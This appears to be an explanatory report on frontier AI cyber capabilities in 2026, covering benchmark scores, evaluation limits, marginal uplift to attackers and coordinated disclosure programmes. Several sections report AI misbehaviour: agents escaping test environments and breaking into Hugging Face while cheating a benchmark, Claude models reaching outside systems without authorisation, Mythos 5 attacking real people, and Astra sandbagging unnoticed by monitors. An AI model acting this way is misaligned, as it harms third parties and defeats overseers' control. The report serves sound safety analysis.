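Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI doubted the score because it suspected contamination, meaning that the model's training data had included test material. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended vulnerability, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to gain access, which earns full marks under the benchmark's rules.

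OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Astra can't have memorised vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, so the zero-days are better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

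In the expert trials, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. Astra could direct up to 64 subagents, AI agents that work on parts of a task. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. In the first trial, Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its Critical rating partly on these two trials.

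Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also compared Astra with Sol and reported the following success rates in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber consists of attacks on current software and devices that have no planted flaws, and CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with many stages.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
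| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra found several zero-days in these tests, including one in a widely deployed database system, but had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular had sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predictions were not very accurate. Astra's evasion score was close to Sol's, which suggests it is not much better at getting past defences that look for intruders. AISI's networks are undefended, so they don't test this ability.

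Irregular's findings do not fully support the Critical rating. OpenAI's definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI has described only two such exploits in any detail, and Irregular observed none. Astra may have had more time and more subagents in OpenAI's trials, which would explain part of the difference. The rating is defensible as a cautious one, but a company less willing to delay its product could have used the same evidence to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold.

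### Results for the newest models

CyScenarioBench allows a rough comparison between companies, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, 36.7%. Astra scored 59% about three months later.

Anthropic has updated Mythos twice since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that this version matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it is better at discovering vulnerabilities and less inclined to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run it. The sandbox finding comes from controlled tests and concerns the model's tendency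 to escape, not its ability to do so, which may well have grown.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse them. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that it found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and built exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel. Maintainers have patched all of them. The 81 can't be compared with the 271 that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview, because Mozilla had fixed those before GPT-6 Cyber searched. Such counts also depend on how long a company searches and how much it spends.

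### Why scores mislead

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on AISI's hardest puzzles, although Epoch AI found Mythos Preview much better at building exploits. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to judge whether a model had reached High, because both were saturated.

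The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. In June 2026 GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, scored 39.5% on the ExploitGym benchmark, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the kind of exploit the test requires, so the model had already reached more than half of the highest achievable score.

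Testers also have to keep up with fast progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI now plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond, because undefended networks will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

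A model may score low because the test limits how long it can run. Mythos Preview was still improving in AISI's exercises when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The gap between two OpenAI models on ExploitBench narrowed after OpenAI raised the limit from 300 turns to 600. A well-funded attacker could run a model for longer than the testers did.

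Refusals can also hide ability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but 90% if the testers counted its refusals as correct. Cyber testers mostly avoid this problem by running models without the safeguards that customers get. Their results show what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, but overstate what an ordinary user could do with the released product.

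A newer worry is that a model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do so without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. This does not show that Astra held back in its cyber tests, and its scores make that unlikely, but it makes a low score less reassuring in future. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits concern conduct, not hacking skill, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

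### How much outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked Anthropic's claims about vulnerabilities fairly thoroughly. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source projects that it rated as serious. Assessors, nearly always from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real. They confirmed 62.4% of the 1,752 as serious, so the model had overrated the severity of almost a third of the real ones.

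Outsiders have had less access to the evidence that determined Astra's rating. Irregular ran its own tests, but OpenAI's employees supervised the expert trials. OpenAI has also withheld the names of the products and the details of the exploits, with good reason, since some systems may remain unpatched. Until it publishes more, outsiders have to take the most important trials largely on trust, much as the NSABB's members had to trust a classified briefing in 2012. Even the public benchmarks are not entirely independent of the companies, since Anthropic supported the development of both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. This is less of a concern because OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, uses them too.

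### The Hugging Face break-in

Testing a model's hacking ability is itself dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face systems. SecurityBuzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability* traced the breach to an unreleased model that was trying to cheat on the benchmark. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* explained that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of the test procedure. The company believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

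The harm from OpenAI's test involved no criminal, and it could have happened even if the company had decided months earlier never to release the model. A release block controls what outsiders do with a model, but the developer's staff still have to run it, often with safeguards off, to find out whether a block is needed.

OpenAI first paused all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer hold on its largest run gave it time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run with tools. Under the new rules OpenAI described on 18 August, staff should stop a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The monitoring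 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. On 1 September, OpenAI had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experiments. The slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI also adapted the hardest ExploitGym tasks to catch models that attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI cautioned in September that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

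Other testers have had similar accidents. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, the earliest in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, and later widened the search to 481 million. In its September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing the uncertainty created by these disclosures.

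AISI had its own incident in July, when Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model often reasoned that these people were part of a simulation. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in reconstructions of the incident, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Better instructions about what is real are therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent such attacks.

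With the usual safeguards off, testers depend heavily on the test environment to contain the model, and that environment is also software. OpenAI measured how well its models could break components similar to those in its own internal systems. Sol defeated 1 of 22 components and Astra defeated 10. All but one of the vulnerabilities in the test were zero-days. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind such components, so Astra could not necessarily have escaped. Given these results, though, a developer has to strengthen its test environment before each more capable model arrives, without knowing how capable that model will be.

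## Marginal uplift to attackers

Marginal uplift is the harm a model's release would add beyond what attackers would do without it. Attackers already have other models and ordinary hacking tools, and they would carry out some of the same attacks anyway. The argument for blocking a release depends on this added harm, but tests of the model measure only how well it attacks software.

### A definition and a worked example

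The marginal uplift of a release is the harm attackers would do over a stated period if the model came out, minus the harm they would do over the same period with the best alternative. The developer either releases the model or doesn't, so at least one of these amounts is always an estimate.

Raw capability is what a model can do in a test. Understanding AI reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code in web pages, in 72% of attempts, compared with fewer than 1% for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had tested only one layer of the browser's defences, so these exploits would not have let a website take over a visitor's computer. A gain in capability also adds little to the danger while attackers can't get the model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber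 produced 948 Linux exploits, more than five times as many as researchers had built with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and that 588 of them used previously unknown vulnerabilities. But OpenAI has given GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers.

Total harm is all the harm attackers do with the model, including harm they would have done without it. If a burglar uses a new crowbar to break into a house he would have broken into with his old one, the burglary is part of the total harm done with the new crowbar, but the new crowbar's marginal uplift is zero.

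Suppose a criminal group spends $10,000 a month trying to break into companies, and each break-in does $200,000 of damage. These numbers are invented.

| Invented figures | Best alternative | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $100 | $50 |
| Attempts per month | 100 | 200 |
| Success rate | 1% | 3% |
| Break-ins per month | 1 | 6 |
| Break-ins per year | 12 | 72 |
| Damage per year | $2.4 million | $14.4 million |

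With the new model, the group manages 72 break-ins a year instead of 12, so the marginal uplift is 60 break-ins, or $12 million. The effects of cheaper attempts and a higher success rate multiply. Cheaper attempts alone would raise the group's break-ins from 1 a month to 2, and a higher success rate alone would raise them to 3, but the two together raise them to 6.

Now suppose that an equally good open-weight model will appear in three months whatever the developer does. Without the release, the group makes 1 break-in a month for three months and 6 a month for the other nine, for a total of 57. The marginal uplift falls to 72 − 57 = 15 break-ins, or $3 million, a quarter of the earlier figure. If the open-weight model instead has a success rate of only 2% at the same price, the uplift is 33 break-ins, because the group still does better with the released model.

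The release may affect when a rival model arrives. Understanding AI noted that competitors copied the main ideas of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months of its release. If withholding the new model meant that an equally good rival arrived in six months instead of three, the uplift in the example would double to 30.

The result also depends on what counts as the best alternative. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported the company's view that such models can give guidance that conventional online sources typically don't. That compares the model with a web search, but attackers in June could also use other AI models, so it probably overstates what the release added.

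Using the latest rival as the baseline can hide a gradual increase in attacks. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model lets the criminal group make one more break-in a month than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release added little, yet together they have raised the number from 1 to 6. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses in one of its criteria, would reveal this increase but exaggerate the effect of any single release.

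### People with and without a model

Experiments that give AI to some people and not to others can measure uplift fairly directly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe one they ran at RAND, commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security exercises, including three complete attacks on practice systems. Half could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

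AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue but did not help equally with every later step.

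Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they exclude everyone who gave up. With 157 people divided by skill and access to AI, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. It is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, and only slightly better evidence that AI helped novices more than technical participants.

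Safeguards also hindered the participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. A parallel trial in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The AI group used models without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to testing the models' full ability to help.

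The trial's results soon went out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Participants in the trial had used chatbots and had up to eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

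This is strong evidence that the operator needs much less skill than a year earlier and that the work has become fast and cheap. It is weaker evidence about what criminals can do, because RAND's staff ran the agent, no novices took part, and nobody defended the targets. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They also warn that such exercises leave out how AI helps defenders.

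The follow-up shows how much attackers can gain when agents replace chatbots, but its agent used models that anyone could already buy. A novice attacking a weak, unpatched system in April 2026 would therefore have gained little from Mythos Preview. The model's marginal uplift had to come mainly from attacks on harder targets or from attackers with more ambitious aims.

Competitions offer larger samples but less control. In NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The teams chose which group to enter, so those with AI may have been more skilled or more committed from the start.

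Accounts of the contest also disagree about who benefited from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) described large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. A team's rank partly reflects the help it got from AI, so neither comparison cleanly separates novices from experts.

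Smaller studies don't settle this. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied one novice and found, much as RAND did, that AI made it easier to get started. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had 41 participants, but only three counted as experts, too few to show much about how AI affects skilled attackers. This gap is serious because the worst attacks are likely to come from people who are already skilled.

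The comparisons between people with and without AI don't measure the marginal uplift of a particular release, because real attackers in 2026 already have plenty of AI and the control groups had none. A trial for a release decision would give one group the new model and the other group the best model already available.

### Whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities

Within days of the April 2026 announcement, security companies began testing whether cheaper or older models could find vulnerabilities that Anthropic had described and maintainers had patched. They focused on a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

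Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw. But Fort had given each model the short piece of code that contained the flaw, along with background information. The question about OpenBSD also directed the models to the relevant behaviour of the code, as a penetration tester (someone paid to look for weaknesses in clients' systems) pointed out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

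A model that always reports a flaw would do well on such a test. After a reader raised this problem, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the FreeBSD code before and after the patch. All six reported the flaw in the unpatched code in every run. Only one consistently identified the patched code as safe, and three wrongly reported a flaw in it in all three runs. A maintainer or attacker who relied on such a model would spend a lot of time on false alarms, though the attacker can discard one as soon as an exploit fails.

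Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave the models less help. The company, which makes code-scanning tools, gave three leading commercial models and two it classed as open-source eight attempts to find the vulnerability in each whole file. None correctly identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, though GPT-5.4 came close on FreeBSD twice. When Semgrep showed them only the relevant function, a short section of the program, all three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time but still had trouble with OpenBSD.

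Fort answers such objections by arguing that a good system narrows the search before the model looks closely. He thinks the expertise built into that system matters more than the model. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gives this view some support. Vidoc's researchers chose the file, but had the model divide it into parts and examine each with a separate agent.

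| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, eight small or cheap models | The relevant function and background | All eight models | One model fully |
| Semgrep, five models | The whole file | No correct finding in eight attempts each | No correct finding in eight attempts each |
| Vidoc Security, Claude Opus 4.6 | A file that the model divided itself | 3 of 3 attempts | 3 of 3 attempts |
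| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 | A file that the model divided itself | 3 of 3 attempts | 0 of 3 attempts |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's attempts. The two companies graded answers differently, but much of the gap probably came from how Vidoc organised the work. An attacker who builds a similar system could get considerably more out of an old model. Vidoc's method fully reproduced a flaw in another program, Botan, but got only partial results on two others. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are hosted models, so these results don't show what an attacker could do with open weights.

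Looking for a known flaw is easier than searching without knowing whether one exists. This objection applies to Fort, Semgrep and Vidoc, who all knew at least which file to examine, but not to the sceptics' strongest result. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who reproduced some of Anthropic's findings and then discovered new zero-days in widely used software. He used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He too credits the system that directs the models.

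An older or cheaper model may even do better on some tasks. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reported that an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding one class of flaw, for $4.29 a run. The comparison was uneven because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method, and the product it tested was set up to look for many classes of flaw at once.

These results make it doubtful that attackers needed Mythos Preview to discover vulnerabilities, but they cast little doubt on its advantage in building exploits. Fort asked models to explain how an exploit might work, not to build one, and none proposed the step that Mythos Preview had used to make its exploit work. He expects the gap to narrow when models have access to tools, but did not test this. Vidoc did not try to reproduce the full exploit either.

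The testers had commercial interests. AISLE (Fort's company) and Vidoc sell systems that find vulnerabilities, so they benefit if customers believe that the system matters more than access to Anthropic's best model. Semgrep sells a competing approach and concluded that results improve when conventional tools filter the code first. Fort and Semgrep published enough of their results for others to check, which matters more than their motives. People who cited Fort's results as proof that a small model could search an entire program by itself are harder to excuse, because he had written that he had not tested this.

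### How far open-weight models trail

In the worked example, a rival model arrived after three months and removed three quarters of the uplift. The replications did not measure the actual delay, but their dates allow a rough estimate for vulnerability discovery. Opus 4.6, which went on sale in February 2026, could find unknown vulnerabilities. By 11 August, when APNIC published its article, a researcher had done the same sort of work with an open-weight model. That suggests a lag of six months or less for at least some discovery tasks, but one researcher's success does not show that the two models are equally good.

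For exploit building, the evidence is mostly forecasts. Anthropic expected capabilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon. Policy writer Dean Ball predicted other countries would have similar models "within a year or two", according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* A foreign developer might keep such a model closed, so Ball's forecast is not quite an estimate of how long open-weight models will take to catch up.

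A lag in months means more when capabilities improve quickly. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals to estimate how long people need for various cyber tasks. It then measured the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had reached that success rate on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

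If that rate continues, the fraction of the leading model's task length that a trailing model can manage is 2 to the power of −*L*/5.7, where *L* is the lag in months. The calculation gives these results:

| Lag | Share of the leader's task length | If the leader manages three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% | about 2 hours |
| 6 months | 48% | about 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 12 months | 23% | about 40 minutes |

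AISI's faster estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, would put a model six months behind at 41% of the leading model's task length. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI required models to succeed 80% of the time, so its task lengths are not directly comparable with Lyptus's.

Such averages are not enough to determine whether a particular attack is possible. If an attack requires a three-hour task, a model that reliably completes two-hour tasks may fail nearly every time, or it may succeed if the attacker runs it repeatedly. Better supporting software can also narrow the gap between a trailing model and the leading ones, as the replications suggest. And a criminal may prefer a weaker open-weight model because the developer can't monitor its use or cut off access.

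Besides using open-weight models, attackers can get unauthorised access to hosted ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models through a programming interface. An estimate of marginal uplift that assumes attackers obey a hosted model's terms will set the baseline too low.

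### Attacks on record

Laboratory studies measure what people or models can do when asked. Evidence of what criminals and governments actually do comes from records of attacks, which rarely show what would have happened without AI.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes one of the largest records of attackers' AI use, Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. As a group, the account holders had used AI at every stage of an attack, and 67.3% had used it to make offensive tools. Anthropic also scored how much its models had helped each account holder, and the share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

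Anthropic concluded that AI was making sophisticated operations easier. The rise in the share of risky accounts fits that conclusion, but the share could also have risen without any change in the attackers if Anthropic had become better at spotting skilled ones or had stopped pursuing minor cases. The study also omits people Anthropic failed to catch and those who used other companies' models. It supports a claim about growing skill among detected users, but is much less informative about how many additional successful attacks Claude made possible.

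In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, and Amazon announced that Russian hackers had used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls worldwide. Understanding AI cites both as signs that models had become useful for attacks. Both predate Mythos Preview, so they are part of the baseline for judging any later release. They are also cases that someone noticed and chose to publicise, and it is easier for investigators to establish that an attacker used AI than whether the attack needed it.

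Understanding AI's stronger argument is that a model can make more attacks worthwhile by lowering their cost, even if it is no better than a human expert. For the past 20 years or so, a motivated and well-funded group could probably have broken into most systems, but it often wasn't worth doing because skilled people were expensive and layered defences made the work tedious. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times on OpenBSD for about $20,000, or $20 a run, and found several flaws. In the worked example, halving the price doubled the number of break-ins without any gain in skill.

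The NCSC's statements from autumn 2026 show how quickly the outlook can change. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, the agency warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months, though experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities vendors were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

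Three weeks later, on 24 November, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if criminals used AI in attacks they would otherwise have carried out without it. The number of AI-assisted attacks can then rise sharply while the total rises much less, and only the increase in harm counts as uplift.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks from software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions. According to the agency, the agents exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave the typical attacker "no new capability". They did make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The agents searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run on many targets.

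One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI tools were highly likely to give more state and non-state actors access to intrusion capability by 2027. The forecast has held up well so far, although the agency's description of the November attacks suggests both that new attackers appeared and that known ones became more productive.

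The NCSC's evidence also has biases, since it depends partly on organisations detecting and reporting attacks. The agents leave signs that defenders can easily spot, so the NCSC is likely to see more of them than of careful human attackers, and it could miss agents designed to be stealthy. Its claim that basic precautions can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen may therefore describe only the easier cases. Martin's report gives no count of attacks, so readers cannot tell how large the marked rise was.

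### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Sceptics can argue that withholding Mythos Preview made little difference. Attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses with cheap tools, and other models could find some of the same vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found very little in curl, whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed similarly on many tests, went on general sale without causing a catastrophe.

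The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the strongest of these points because it concerns an actual release, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were similar mainly at general hacking tasks and at working with known flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites a test by the security company XBOW, where Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites from their source code. Epoch AI likewise found a clear gap in building exploits. The lack of a catastrophe in the first months is also weak evidence, since intruders may stay hidden and victims may not learn whether an attacker used AI.

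Stenberg's result is good evidence about curl, but it doesn't generalize well to other software because curl is so heavily audited and does far fewer things than a browser or an operating system. Mozilla's experience with Firefox was very different. The lesson from curl is that marginal uplift shrinks when defenders have already used the best available tools, which helps well-maintained projects but not neglected ones.

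Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued in response to the announcement that outsiders could not tell whether the showcased discoveries were representative without knowing how often the model raised false alarms. Outside reviewers later confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they checked, which partly addresses this doubt. But nobody outside Anthropic had checked the other 21,119 findings by 22 May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The confirmation rate applies to those only if the reviewed findings were typical.

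Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, partly because it can confirm a flaw by building an exploit. Maintainers and attackers then need less time to sort the results. An attacker with a few skilled staff could therefore cover more targets, even if an older model would eventually have found the same flaws.

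The same article on Schneier's blog suggested that Mythos would be weakest on software unlike its training material, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and old embedded systems. If so, releasing it would have increased the risk least for some of the equipment that is hardest to patch. AISI's later results make this less reassuring, because the version Anthropic gave its partners sometimes completed the Cooling Tower exercise.

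The sceptics are probably right that the uplift was small for simple attacks and that, for finding vulnerabilities, it was smaller than many people assumed. They have not shown this for building exploits against well-defended software, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of models that attackers could use. By late 2026 the same model would help attackers less, because the alternatives have improved.

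Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much their models could help attackers. These reports would be most useful if developers specified the alternative model used for comparison, the type of attacker and the time period, and repeated the comparison whenever a strong open-weight model appeared.

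## Holding a model back so that defenders can repair first

A developer can give its model to defenders first, so that they can repair software before attackers have anything comparable. This head start lasts until rival models catch up. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations, is the main public test of the idea.

### What Anthropic did

When Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026, it warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to people not committed to using them safely. The partners were to search their own products and open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) for security flaws and fix them.

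Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $2.5 million in cash to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million in cash to the Apache Software Foundation.

About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security (TNW, 2026). In October it moved the project's members into one of its new tiers of vetted access.

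### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. After the model found the flaw, defenders still had to repair it.

Under Anthropic's procedure, its staff or an outside security firm reproduce a finding, reassess how serious it is, and check whether a fix already exists. They then write a report for the maintainers. The wolfSSL maintainers had released a patch by 22 May. But manufacturers that build wolfSSL into their products still have to pass the patch on, and many owners then have to install it. Nobody has published a count of the devices that remain vulnerable.

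Anthropic's reports follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainers first and the public later. The usual limit is 90 days. If a patch comes sooner, the limit is about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* announced shorter disclosure deadlines. The company had seen more cases of different people finding the same flaw, and no longer believed that a reported flaw would stay private for months.

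| Anthropic's time limits | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a serious flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if maintainers don't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

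Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. The company will agree on separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

Google's Project Zero is moving the same way, but more slowly. It used to allow 90 days for a patch and 30 more for users to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) drops the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will shorten this period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Software companies, still learning to work faster, had warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed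 flaws. Silvanovich agreed that secrecy still has some short-term value, though less than before.

### Where the repairs get stuck

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of its work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the first totals to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
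|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

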